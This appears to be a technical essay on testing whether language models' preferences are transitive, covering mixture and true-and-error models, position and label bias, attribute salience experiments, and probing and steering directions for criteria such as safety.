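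*Transitivity of preferences* illustrates the difference with two academics who choose where to meet their students. One teaches in three different buildings and always picks the place nearest to where she has just taught. She chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two times in three. These choices form a majority cycle, even though her ranking is transitive on any given day. The other academic makes the same three choices 90%, 90% and 30% of the time. He has no majority cycle, but no teaching schedule could produce these rates, because they sum to 2.1 and the maximum for any mix of transitive rankings is 2.

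### Two orderings with errors

A model that switches between two rankings cannot produce a majority cycle if it follows each without error, because the more frequent ranking prevails wherever they disagree. With errors, a cycle is possible. Suppose a model follows the speed ranking X, Y, Z in 45% of choices and the safety ranking Z, Y, X in the other 55%. When it follows the safety ranking, it picks the wrong plan 40% of the time if the safety gap is 2 points (X and Y, or Y and Z), but never if the gap is 4 points (X and Z). X then beats Y 67% of the time (0.45 + 0.55 × 0.4), Y beats Z equally often, and Z beats X 55% of the time. The two-attribute triple in the running example therefore rules out switching between two rankings only if the model follows both reliably.

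### Estimating errors from reversals

Birnbaum uses repeated choices to estimate errors separately from preferences. In his true-and-error model, a person has a true preference on each pair during a session, but picks the other option by mistake with probability e, which is less than one half. If the same pair appears twice in a session, the two answers differ when exactly one of them is a mistake. The chance of a reversal is therefore

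e(1 − e) + (1 − e)e = 2e(1 − e),

whichever option the person prefers. If 32% of repeated choices reverse, the error rate is 0.2, because 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The calculation makes no assumption about whether the preferences are transitive, and each pair can have its own error rate.

The experimenter can then estimate how often each pattern of true preferences occurs. Three pairs allow eight patterns, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) gives an invented example with 200 rounds of choices. The person picks A over B 79.5% of the time, B over C 60% and C over A 40.5%. Taken separately, these rates show no majority cycle, and they sum to only 1.8. But in 82 rounds the three answers form a cycle, 71 times in one direction and 11 times in the other. The true-and-error model fits best if the person truly has cyclic preferences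 in 66% of the rounds and the ranking A, C, B in the rest.

### Are the answers independent?

When Michel Regenwetter and his co-authors test mixtures of orderings, they assume that each answer comes from a fresh draw, independent of the person's other answers. In *Transitivity of preferences*, they recommend placing unrelated choices between the important ones to make this assumption more plausible. Birnbaum objects that people keep their preferences for a while, so their answers are not independent. He reanalysed an experiment in which 327 people chose twice between each pair of five gambles. Independence of answers failed badly on all ten pairs, while a model with independent errors fitted all ten. In Regenwetter's own experiment, 15 of 18 participants gave less consistent answers across two rounds of choices the further apart the rounds were.

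Regenwetter and Birnbaum also disagree about what counts as evidence against transitivity. A person might choose X over Y 90% of the time, Y over Z 90% of the time, and Z over X 30% of the time. In Regenwetter's model, no one who draws from transitive orderings can produce these rates, because they sum to more than 2. But a person with the single ranking X, Y, Z can produce them in Birnbaum's model by making errors 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% of the time on the third. If error rates can differ between pairs, a sum above 2 is not enough to establish a cycle.

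For people, the evidence on independence favours Birnbaum. But a language model that sees each pair in a new conversation has no memory of earlier trials, so its answers to a fixed prompt are independent by construction, as Regenwetter's method requires.

But this independence also makes Birnbaum's method much less useful. A model that picks X over Y 80% of the time will reverse its choice between two trials 32% of the time, and the formula gives an error rate of 0.2. The analysis will attribute all the variation to errors around a constant preference for X, even if the model was switching between orderings. As Birnbaum notes, independent draws from a mixture and a single true pattern with errors can make identical predictions. Running more repetitions in new conversations therefore cannot distinguish them.

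When a model answers with a single token, the network makes the same calculation each time it gets the same prompt, and the answers differ only because of the random draw at the end. A mixture of orderings may describe the answer probabilities, but the network doesn't activate one ordering on one trial and another on the next. A model that reasons first might switch orderings between trials, because its written reasoning can use speed as the criterion in one trial and safety in another. An experimenter could also ask about all the pairs twice in one conversation and repeat this in many conversations. This would make the true-and-error model informative again, though the language model might copy its earlier answers.

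A majority cycle whose rates sum to more than 2, as in the last row of the table, is hard to explain under either side's assumptions. A single ranking with error rates below one half never produces a majority cycle. Adding errors to a mixture doesn't explain the result if the error rate on a pair is the same whichever ordering the model follows. Such errors pull every rate towards 50%, so without them all three rates would be even higher and would still sum to more than 2, which a mixture without errors can't produce. The only exception is errors that depend on the ordering as well as the pair, like those in the safety example.

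### Response times

*Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2023) uses response times to separate cycles from noise in people's choices. If errors are more common in one direction than the other, someone who prefers X may still choose Y more than half the time. But people decide faster when one option is clearly better for them. The paper shows when choice rates and response times together reveal the underlying preference, whatever form the noise takes.

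They applied this method to two existing datasets of choices between lotteries. Among the cycles for which the method revealed the underlying preferences, those preferences were nontransitive in 19% of cases in one dataset and 14% in the other. Most of these nontransitive cycles involved a series of small trade-offs, such as giving up a little money for a slightly better chance of winning, followed by one large trade-off in the opposite direction. Tversky designed his gambles to produce similar cycles.

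The method does not directly apply to language models. A network does the same amount of calculation to produce one token whether the choice is easy or hard, so its speed is a poor measure of the strength of a preference. The length of a model's written reasoning might be a substitute, but a researcher would first have to show that closer choices lead to longer reasoning.

### Order, labels and wording

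None of these methods can rule out a prompt artefact. A model that always picks the first option produces a perfect cycle if the experimenter shows the pairs in rotation, as X and Y, Y and Z, Z and X. The rates sum to 3, the highest possible value, with no noise. If the experimenter lists X before Z instead, the same model produces the perfect ranking X, Y, Z.

If a cycle comes from a preference for one position, swapping the order within every pair makes it run the other way. A cycle that runs in the same direction in both orders cannot come from a single ranking plus a constant preference for one position. To reverse the choice between the top-ranked and bottom-ranked options, the position effect would have to favour the bottom-ranked option both when it comes first and when it comes second.

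The labels should be swapped as well as the order. If the first option is always "1" and the second always "2", a preference for the number 1 can't be distinguished from a preference for the first position. A crossed design combines both orders with both ways of assigning the labels, and repeats all four combinations in several wordings. Four wordings would give 16 conditions, and 50 answers per pair in each condition would come to 2,400 answers for the three pairs in a triple. The wordings should differ only in ways that don't affect the meaning, since deliberately emphasizing an attribute is a different experiment.

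Each triple then needs a separate test within each condition, because averaging across conditions can create a cycle. Wasson and colleagues give an example. In one condition, X beats Y 90% of the time, Y beats Z 60% and X beats Z 90%, so the ranking is X, Y, Z. In another, the same rates are 20%, 90% and 0%, so the ranking is Y, Z, X. On average, X beats Y 55% of the time, Y beats Z 75% and Z beats X 55%, which forms a cycle even though neither condition has one.

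Averaging affects the test for a mixture differently. If the rates in every condition fit a mixture of orderings, their average must fit one too. But the average can fit even when none of the conditions does.

Even within one condition, strong transitivity can fail because of the order in which options are listed. Suppose a model with one ranking would choose X over Y 60% of the time, Y over Z 60%, and X over Z 70%, but being listed first adds 8 percentage points to an option's share. If the experimenter lists Z before X and Y, and X before Y, then X beats Y 68% of the time, Y beats Z 52%, and X beats Z 62%. Strong transitivity fails because 62% is less than 68%, although the model has one ranking and a small position bias.

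### Evidence for several orderings

Chawla and colleagues tested whether a single ranking could explain the choices of seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They used four tasks with 50 items each:

- which of two jokes is funnier
- which of two people a runaway car should sacrifice
- which of two US cities has the larger population
- which of two isotopes has the longer half-life

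Each model compared all 1,225 pairs in a task, in both orders and with four prompt wordings. Two of the wordings gave the model a role, such as professional comedian.

To test the choices against a single ranking, Chawla and colleagues scored each item by its average win rate. They then fitted a curve that turned the difference between two scores into a probability of winning, requiring only that a larger difference never lowered the probability. They simulated 1,000 datasets from this curve and measured how far each fell short of strong transitivity. The real choices fell further short than the simulated ones in nearly all cases.

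The result held within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The median excess over the simulations ranged from 0.02 percentage points for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 9.2 points for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemma. At least some of the failures were majority cycles. For example, GPT-OSS 20B sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

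The test is good evidence against one ranking with the same kind of noise on every pair, but Chawla and colleagues don't report how many triples form a majority cycle. Position bias could cause some of the failures within a fixed order, as in the example above. Pooling both orders largely cancels this bias, but the pooled data also mix four wordings. The random letters that the models used to identify the options could also have an effect, because the published procedure draws them once per pair and keeps them attached to the same items in every condition. If a model prefers some letters to others, this would distort the pairs differently, and neither swapping the order nor changing the wording would remove the distortion.

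To explain the failures, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture of up to five orderings. In their model, each choice follows one of these orderings, with some noise and some chance of being a coin toss. They summarized the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if one ordering has all the weight and rises as the weight spreads across orderings.

| Model | Car dilemma | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
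|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

*The fitting procedure did not converge well.

Human answers to the car dilemma gave 2.57. The most common human ordering, with 59% of the weight, protected children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, protected people of high status, such as doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B had only the first of these orderings.

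These counts don't match the failures of strong transitivity very well. Gemma 4 31B failed the test against a single ranking on all four tasks, but the mixture model found only one ordering on three of them. OLMo 3 7B had a median excess of 7.7 points on half-lives, one of the largest of any model, and the mixture model again found only one ordering. Something other than a mixture must be causing those failures, such as position, labels or a way of comparing options that the mixture model leaves out.

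The highest counts should also be treated with caution. Two are close to the maximum of five, and when Chawla and colleagues tested their method on artificial data, it worked less well with five orderings than with fewer. The artificial data always came from a mixture, so they don't show how many orderings the method would report for a model that compares options attribute by attribute.

Prediction is a better test of the extra orderings than fit. Chawla and colleagues hid a fifth of the pairs at a time, fitted each model to the rest and predicted the hidden ones. The mixture usually predicted at least as well as a single ranking. Its advantage was largest on the car dilemma and half-lives, and small or absent on jokes and cities. They attribute the weak results there to those tasks having close to one ordering, but several of the counts in the table are well above 1. Beating a single ranking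 also doesn't show that a mixture is better than the other explanations for cycles, which they left out of the comparison.

The factual tasks show why a model's orderings may not reflect its values. A city has one population, so criteria should not conflict, but four of the seven models still had more than two effective orderings. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two of its orderings and 41st in the most common one. Chawla and colleagues call such lasting errors about particular items "structured confusion". If confusion about one city can produce an extra ordering, several orderings on a moral task are weak evidence of several evaluators.

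### Evidence against a mixture

Wasson and colleagues tested directly whether any mixture of orderings could produce a model's choices. They gave the model short descriptions of two wrongful acts and asked which was worse. Each act violated one of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. They used six groups of seven descriptions, from more to less serious, and tested each group in both presentation orders. With five models, this made 60 choice sets of 21 pairs each.

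For seven options, satisfying the triangle inequality on every triple is necessary but not sufficient for the rates to come from a mixture of orderings. Wasson and colleagues therefore checked whether some weighting of all 5,040 possible orderings would reproduce the 21 pairwise rates. Such a weighting existed for 13 of the 60 sets (22%), five each from GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 and three from Grok 4.1 Fast. Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 2.5 Flash had none. Weak stochastic transitivity held in 36 sets. Eight sets followed a single ranking at least 90% of the time on every pair.

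The 22% figure probably makes mixtures look worse than they are. Because Wasson and colleagues read the probabilities directly, they left almost no room for error, and a tiny excess on one triple was enough to fail a whole set. Some of the sets that followed one ranking at least 90% of the time failed for this reason or a similar one. For example, if X beats Y and Y beats Z 99% of the time, and Z beats X 5% of the time, the sum is 2.03, just over the limit of 2. No fixed mixture can produce these rates, although they are very close to a perfect ranking. Birnbaum had already warned that a mixture model without errors is too easy to reject. Song and colleagues required stronger evidence before counting a violation, and found violations in fewer than 2% of their comparisons with gambles. Measuring how far each set is from the nearest mixture would be more informative.

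Presentation order had a large effect. In 26 of 30 comparisons (87%), swapping the order changed the ranking or the triples that violated transitivity. This criterion is strict, since exchanging two neighbours in a ranking of seven counts as a change, and two of GPT-5.2's comparisons differed only in that way. Other changes were much larger. In the fifth group, 20 of Llama 4's 21 preferences changed direction, which almost completely reversed its ranking. On those 20 pairs, it must have favoured the same position both times, whatever the description said. Both versions are still among the 36 sets that satisfy weak transitivity, so passing that test doesn't show that a model is responding to the content.

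### Can differences in design explain the disagreement?

Chawla and colleagues found that several orderings often describe a model's choices better than one, while Wasson and colleagues found that even the best possible mixture of orderings usually fails to match the choices exactly. Both findings can be true of the same model, so the studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The noise and coin tosses in Chawla and colleagues' mixture are equivalent to mixtures of orderings, so it can never produce a sum above 2. If a set of choice rates fails Wasson and colleagues' test, Chawla and colleagues' mixture therefore can't fit those rates exactly either, though it may still predict them quite well.

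Pooling results across sets or prompts probably explains part of the remaining difference. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's rates over all 12 of its sets, the averages fit a mixture of rankings for four of the five models, including Gemini, whose rates had not fit one in any single set. Chawla and colleagues fitted their mixture to answers from four wordings and both orders, so some of its rankings might belong to particular prompts, such as one for when the model plays a comedian and another for when it doesn't. They repeated the single-ranking test within each condition but did not report repeating the mixture test.

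Reasoning may matter too, because it can lead a model to use different criteria on different trials. Chawla and colleagues included several models that reason before they answer, while Wasson and colleagues turned reasoning off. The best way to learn which of these differences matters would be to run the same models on the same items with and without reasoning, and to fit the mixture separately for each wording after balancing order and labels.

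Wasson and colleagues' results contain one promising candidate for a real cycle. In the second group, the same triple violated weak transitivity in both presentation orders, for both GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. It consists of a staff member interrupting a mayor's speech, a boy telling a woman that she looks like her overweight bulldog, and a former US general saying he would never buy an American product. The way they list the triple suggests that the cycle ran in the same direction each time, which position bias alone would not produce. They used only one wording, so the cycle still needs testing in others. DeepSeek V3.2 is an open-weight model, so a researcher could also examine the cycle inside the network.

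## Changing how much an attribute stands out

A cycle that survives the checks for noise and prompt artefacts still has several possible causes. An experimenter can narrow them down by keeping the plans fixed and changing the salience of an attribute, which is how much the presentation makes it stand out to the model. The gain of such a change is the factor by which it multiplies the effect of differences on that attribute. If bold type makes every difference in safety count 25% more, its gain is 1.25.

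### From one ranking to its opposite

In the running example, safety decides between two plans if they differ in safety by 3 or more, and otherwise speed decides. With a gain of g, the safety gap of 2 between neighbouring plans counts as 2g, and the gap of 4 between X and Z counts as 4g. A cycle requires speed to decide between neighbours (2g < 3) and safety to decide between X and Z (4g ≥ 3), so it exists when 0.75 ≤ g < 1.5.

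| Gain | Gap between neighbours counts as | Gap between X and Z counts as | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | ranking X, Y, Z |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 3 | cycle |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | cycle |
| 1.25 | 2.5 | 5 | cycle |
| 1.5 | 3 | 6 | ranking Z, Y, X |

With three evenly spaced options, the top of the band of gains that produce a cycle is always twice the bottom, which is narrow enough to miss. An experimenter who tried only gains of 0.5 and 2 would see two opposite rankings and no cycle. Five plans with the same spacing produce at least one cycle for any gain from 0.375 up to 1.5, so a longer chain helps here too.

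The experimenter can measure a layout's gain with the threshold series described earlier, in which one plan's safety deficit widens until the model switches. If the model switches at a gap of 3 in the plain prompt and 2.4 in bold type, the gain is 3/2.4, or 1.25. The prediction for the triple then has no free parameters. The triple should cycle in every layout whose measured threshold is above 2 and at most 4.

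A cycle's disappearance when the prompt changes is weak evidence on its own, because almost any disturbance could have removed the cycle. For example, the new wording might have weakened a preference for certain labels or confused the model. A change from the ranking X, Y, Z to a cycle and then to the ranking Z, Y, X is much less likely to happen by accident. As the gain rises, the choice between X and Z has to flip first, the other two choices have to flip later, at twice that gain, and every flip has to favour the safer plan. A model that adds up weighted scores can also reverse its ranking, but it shows no cycle in between, because Y lies halfway between X and Z and all three choices therefore flip at the same gain.

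The exact range of gains that produces the cycle depends on the rule. In the additive difference model with the cubed safety function, it is about 0.72 to 1.14. The two rules differ more sharply when the experimenter emphasizes speed. Tripling the effect of speed differences changes no preferences under the threshold rule, because speed already decides every pair that safety does not decide. Under the cubed rule, it makes X beat Z by 12 to 10.7, and the cycle becomes the ranking X, Y, Z.

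### What the other causes predict

If emphasis only makes the answers noisier, all three choice rates drift towards 50%. A cycle with rates of 80% might weaken to 60% and then vanish, but it wouldn't turn into a ranking by safety.

Position bias is a more serious problem because it can imitate the whole passage. Suppose a model adds speed to g times safety and gives the plan listed first a bonus of 1 point. The experimenter lists X before Y, Y before Z, and Z before X. X then beats Y if 9 + 2g + 1 is more than 7 + 4g, which is true for gains below 1.5, and Y beats Z for the same gains. Z beats X for gains above 0.75. The model therefore cycles over the same range of gains as the running example, even though it has one evaluator and no threshold. Reversing the order within each pair reveals the bias, because the cycle then runs in the opposite direction, for gains between 0.5 and 1.25. The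 passage counts as evidence only if it appears in the same direction in both orders.

Models with sensible preferences can still be biased by how options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models responded coherently to the economic content of investment portfolios but weighted identical portfolios differently when their labels or positions changed. In Wasson and colleagues' experiment, swapping the presentation order changed whether weak stochastic transitivity held in 8 of 30 comparisons. In one of the 30, the swap moved physical harm from most serious to second least serious in Grok's ranking of violations. The effect of making an attribute stand out has to be compared with the size of these changes.

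If the model's choices come from a mixture of orderings, emphasizing safety should raise the share that follow the safety ranking. If the model switches between the rankings X, Y, Z and Z, Y, X without errors, all three majority choices flip when that share passes 50%, so there is no cycle. If it also makes the errors from the previous section, often misapplying the safety ranking to small gaps, a cycle appears while the share is between 50% and about 83%. But the rates at which it chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X never sum to more than 2. A model that follows the threshold rule 90% of the time on every pair would reach 2.7 inside the band, which is too high for any fixed mixture.

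A mixture of three rankings, like those of the marriage partners x, y and z, can produce a cycle even without errors. Emphasizing wealth until it determines more than half the choices replaces the cycle with the wealth ranking, z, x, y. Removing wealth leaves the ranking by intelligence or by looks, whichever is more frequent, and neither is the reverse of z, x, y. Chawla and colleagues list three ways that transitive parts can produce cycles: comparison on several dimensions, correlated noise and aggregation. They pursue only aggregation. Varying the emphasis on an attribute is one way to test comparison on several dimensions against aggregation.

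Changing how much an attribute stands out can't distinguish a model with several criteria from one with a single evaluator whose weights depend on the pair being compared. The evaluator in the first section gives a point of safety a weight of 0.5 when the gap is small and 2 when it is large. If emphasis multiplies both weights by the same gain, that evaluator ranks the options X, Y, Z when the gain is below 0.5, cycles when it is between 0.5 and 2, and ranks them Z, Y, X when it is above 2. Distinguishing this evaluator from separate criteria requires an intervention inside the network.

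### Ways to change the emphasis

Varying the display format is the least explicit way to change how much an attribute stands out. An experimenter can show safety as a number, a row of symbols or a phrase, while speed stays a number. More precise values may also draw more attention, as with "4.0" against "6.0" rather than "fairly low" against "moderate". But coarse descriptions also remove information. If plans with safety scores of 2 and 4 are both described as "low", the model can't tell which is safer. This rounding can't by itself produce a preference cycle in a model with a single evaluator, because each plan still has the same description in every comparison.

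The experimenter can also mention safety first, or mention it twice. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) has a useful design for this. Its options are drugs, policies or software, each described by four attributes that take one of three levels, and each option in a pair is better on at least one attribute. Each problem appears with the attributes in two orders, and each order is shown both with and without the options swapped. The option labelled A always comes first, so the swap doesn't separate a preference for the label from a preference for the position.

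There is good evidence that the order in which a prompt lists criteria affects the scores given by models acting as judges. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had such judges score stories on six criteria and summaries on four, and varied the order of the criteria. In 58 of 60 combinations of a judge and a criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's place in the list. Reordering therefore works as a manipulation, although it may change how the judge interprets a criterion as well as how much the criterion counts.

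Withholding an attribute is the extreme case. Without the safety scores, the gain on safety is zero and the model should rank the plans X, Y, Z. Without the speed scores, a safety criterion that responds only to gaps of 3 or more leaves neighbouring plans tied, whereas a full safety evaluator ranks them Z, Y, X. The second result is ambiguous because a model that normally ignores small safety gaps might use them when it has no other information to rank the plans by. *Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (2026) gives this method a theoretical basis. It treats the set of displayed attributes as something the experimenter varies along with the options, and shows that choices made with one attribute displayed are enough to estimate its models' parameters.

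Finally, researchers can tell the model in the prompt to give safety more weight. Instructions are easy to vary in strength, from "slightly more" to "much more", and probably have the largest effects, but they are also the hardest to interpret.

### Pie charts and numbers

The best-documented example of changing how attributes are displayed comes from studies of people. Preferences among Tversky's gambles form a cycle only when the threshold is in a middle range. Birnbaum and Gutierrez noted that people should rank the gambles by their chances of winning if the threshold is lower, and by their prizes if it is higher. The running example shows the same transition, except that the gain varies instead of the threshold.

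In their first experiment, they showed the chances as numbers and found few cycles. They suspected that Tversky had found more mainly because his discs showed the chances without numbers. In their second experiment, they therefore used pie charts and randomly assigned people to see the charts alone or with percentages. A follow-up repeated this experiment with people recruited on the web. Everyone chose twice between each pair, with the positions swapped the second time.

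The table covers gambles a, c and e. The third column shows the number of people who gave the predicted cycle (a over c, c over e, e over a) both times. The last column shows the estimated number of people who had true cycles in either direction, using the true-and-error model to allow for mistakes.

| Display of the chances | Participants | Repeated the predicted cycle | Estimated true cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
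| Numbers, small prizes | 417 students | 5 | about 5% |
| Numbers, prizes 100 times as large | 327 students | 1 | about 1% |
| Charts with numbers | 161 students | 2 | 1.8% |
| Charts with numbers | 139 web recruits | 1 | 1.1% |
| Charts only | 160 students | 4 | 5.8% |
| Charts only | 201 web recruits | 7 | 5.8% |

The apparent exception in the first row is weak evidence, because another five people there repeated the opposite cycle, which a threshold on the chances doesn't predict. With charts only, nearly all the estimated cycles ran in the predicted direction. In the randomized comparison, which is the most reliable, 11 of 361 people repeated the predicted cycle with charts only, compared with 3 of 300 when they also saw numbers. By Tversky's looser standard, the figures among students were 27 of 160 with charts only and 10 of 161 with numbers as well. The display made a difference, but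 even without numbers about 94% of people were transitive.

Only half of the expected shift appeared, from ranking by chances, through the cycle, to ranking by prize. Among the web recruits, 67% consistently ranked the three gambles by their chances when they saw numbers, and 54% did so when they saw only charts. If hiding the numbers had lowered the gain far enough, some people should have moved beyond the cycle to the opposite ranking, by prize. That ranking did not become more common, as 10 of 139 people gave it consistently with numbers and 10 of 201 without.

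The cycles may come from a single evaluator whose perception of each chance depends on the chance next to it, rather than from competing criteria. Birnbaum and Gutierrez argue for this explanation, in which people saw two similar sectors as equal and then valued the gambles in the ordinary way, by combining chance with prize. For 26 of the 37 students who met Tversky's looser standard, a shared chance of winning affected every choice between two further gambles as this valuation implies. Like the results for the linked gambles, this counts against threshold rules and the additive difference model.

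If their explanation is right, Tversky's layout should make differences between sectors harder to see and cycles more common, which would be easy to test. Tversky centred each sector on a vertical line, so the difference between two sectors was split between both edges. Birnbaum and Gutierrez lined up one edge, which put the whole difference on the other.

For language models, the closest comparison is Song and colleagues' test of six text formats. With percentages, 8 of 300 comparisons counted as violations of transitivity, against 3 of 300 with fractions. These numbers are too small to support a conclusion, especially since one model produced most of the violations. Some prompts also shortened 8/24 to 1/3, which makes it harder to compare with 7/24. The gain account predicts that a format will move the model towards ranking the options by probability or by prize, but a count of violations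 doesn't show which way the model moved.

### Does an instruction reveal a criterion or install one?

A model that follows instructions will rank plans by safety if the prompt says that safety matters most, whether or not it had a safety criterion before. An instruction to ignore small differences in safety could even create the threshold rule that produces the cycle, so the experiment would measure how well the model follows instructions rather than which criteria it already had.

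This objection is serious, because much smaller changes in a prompt can alter preferences. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between names, cities or numbers, and found that the choice of prompt activated or suppressed each preference. One of the occasional outliers was a prompt that simply asked the model to identify its preferred option.

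Instructions also seem to leave some of a model's earlier preferences in place. *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (2025) gave Qwen3 models explicit criteria for judging pairs of responses. Changing the criteria could make the judges favour either response, but they were consistently less accurate in one direction. The paper attributes this gap to crowd preferences absorbed in training. A choice made under instruction therefore probably reflects both the instruction and older preferences, and the experimenter needs a way to separate them.

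It helps to start from a cycle that appears without any instruction, because an added instruction can't explain it. The experimenter can then try to produce the same shift in preferences with implicit changes, such as reordering the attributes or reformatting the scores. The objection can still apply to these changes, since a model may infer from a repeated safety score that the user cares about safety, but they don't tell the model what rule to apply.

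A more direct test is to emphasize an irrelevant attribute. The experimenter replaces the safety scores of 2, 4 and 6 with file numbers of 2, 4 and 6, and tells the model to give the higher file number more weight, using the same wording as before. If increasing the emphasis moves the model from the speed ranking through a cycle to the file-number ranking, then emphasis alone can create a criterion, including its threshold, and the safety result is little evidence that the model already had one. If the file numbers have little effect at the same strength of emphasis, the safety instruction is probably acting on something the model already had.

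The experimenter should also emphasize safety when the plans are equally safe. If the emphasis acts only as a gain, it multiplies the difference in safety, which is zero here. A model that chooses a plan with speed 9 and safety 4 over one with speed 7 and safety 4 should then keep choosing it at the same rate. If the rate falls, the emphasis has some other effect. It might be adding noise, or leading the model to treat speed as a sign of danger.

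The last check is whether the model identifies the safer plan and the faster plan as accurately with the emphasis as without it. Birnbaum and Gutierrez's experiment would probably have failed this check, because they explain their result by saying that people who weren't given numbers couldn't tell the chances apart. Each question should be asked with the plans in both orders. *CriterAlign* (2026), a method for judging computer code, is based on the finding that position can bias a verdict on a single criterion as well as an overall verdict, so it keeps only the verdicts that stay the same when the options are swapped. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) uses judge prompts that present each requirement separately or all of them together, and comparing those two formats here would show whether including speed in the prompt changes how a model judges safety.

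### Experiments on language-model judges

A non-exhaustive search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that varies the emphasis on one criterion and reports the effect on transitivity. In the closest study, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compare answers that three other systems had given to the same instruction. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were nontransitive for 4% to 8.5% of instructions, most often when the three systems were of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were nontransitive for 21% to 23%, but the position of the answers affected at least one of its comparisons for over 96% of instructions.

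Xu and colleagues then changed the prompt. Adding a checklist of things to evaluate slightly reduced the number of nontransitive cases. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced position bias but made nontransitive preferences more common, and allowing ties increased both position bias and nontransitivity. The checklist brings in many criteria at once, so it doesn't change the emphasis on one relative to another. The small drop in cycles could also mean that the judge had become more consistent.

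Some of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles remained even on instructions where it favoured the same answer in both orders. Xu and colleagues attribute these cycles to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", an explanation close to the hypothesis that several criteria compete. Changing the emphasis on one criterion at a time could test that explanation.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also found more intransitivity in pairwise rankings when judges reasoned first, although their accuracy improved. An instruction about safety could therefore change how often a model cycles by making it deliberate longer, regardless of which attribute the instruction names. The file-number instruction also controls for this if it has the same length and structure.

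The missing experiment would take little compute. Seven levels of emphasis, the 16 combinations of order, labels and wording from the previous section, and three pairs make 336 prompts. If the model answers with one token and its token probabilities are available, each prompt needs to run only once. Otherwise, sampling 50 answers per prompt would take 16,800 answers for one triple. Each control triple or control instruction would add the same number again.

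## Finding an internal direction for each criterion

Before intervening on a criterion such as safety, researchers have to find what represents it inside the network. Each layer computes several thousand activations for every token, and no single activation is likely to represent safety. Researchers therefore look for a direction, which is a combination of activations that rises and falls with the criterion.

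### Probes, mean differences and learned features

A linear probe estimates a quantity as a weighted sum of activations:

û = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations at one layer and one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and û is the estimate. To find a direction for safety, the researcher runs the model on many plans with known safety scores and chooses the w and b that bring the estimates closest to those scores. There are often more weights than examples, so the fit usually includes a penalty on large weights. The weights w also define a direction in the space of activations, so the researcher can steer along that direction later.

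A simpler method is to take the mean difference, which is the average activation over safe plans minus the average activation over dangerous plans.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as the sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction. This method could find a criterion that the researcher hadn't thought of, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature represents, and safety may be spread over several features. The forum post *making linear probes interpretable* combines sparse autoencoders with probes. It trains a probe on the features' strengths so that most features get a weight of zero, then adds up the directions of the rest.

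*AXBENCH* (2025) benchmarks these methods and scores concept detection separately from steering. According to the summary in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), mean differences detected concepts best on Google's Gemma-2 models, but prompting steered the models better than any method that edited their activations.

### Why the best probe may steer badly

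Suppose one activation rises with both a plan's safety and the length of its description, while another rises only with length. The best safety probe subtracts the second activation from the first to cancel out length. Steering along the probe's weights therefore raises the first activation but also lowers the second, which has nothing to do with safety. The mean difference between safe and dangerous plans of similar length involves only the first activation, because the second has the same average in both groups.

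Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between these two:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the mean difference, Σ describes how the activations vary among texts with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, as the probe in the length example does. As λ grows, the correction shrinks and the direction approaches that of the mean difference.

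They looked for directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. To compare the directions fairly, they chose steering strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for reading was. When they repeated the analysis at ten depths in each model, this held in 59 of 60 cases.

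It is less clear how close the direction should be to the mean difference. For sentiment, an intermediate direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched.

The opposite gap also appears in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), which describes directions that make a model carry out a task even though applying the model's output layer to the intermediate activations does not reveal the answer. By contrast, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found across 24 families of concepts that steering with mean differences works when the concept lines up with the output layer. Steering towards a continent changed the probability of the answer by 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while steering towards concepts related to odd and even numbers, which line up poorly,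 typically changed it by less than 0.01. The papers may disagree because they build their steering vectors differently.

A high probe score is therefore a poor reason to choose a direction for steering. The researcher should try several directions and layers and select among them by their effect on the model's choices between plans outside the cyclic triple.

### Representing safety and counting it in a plan's favour

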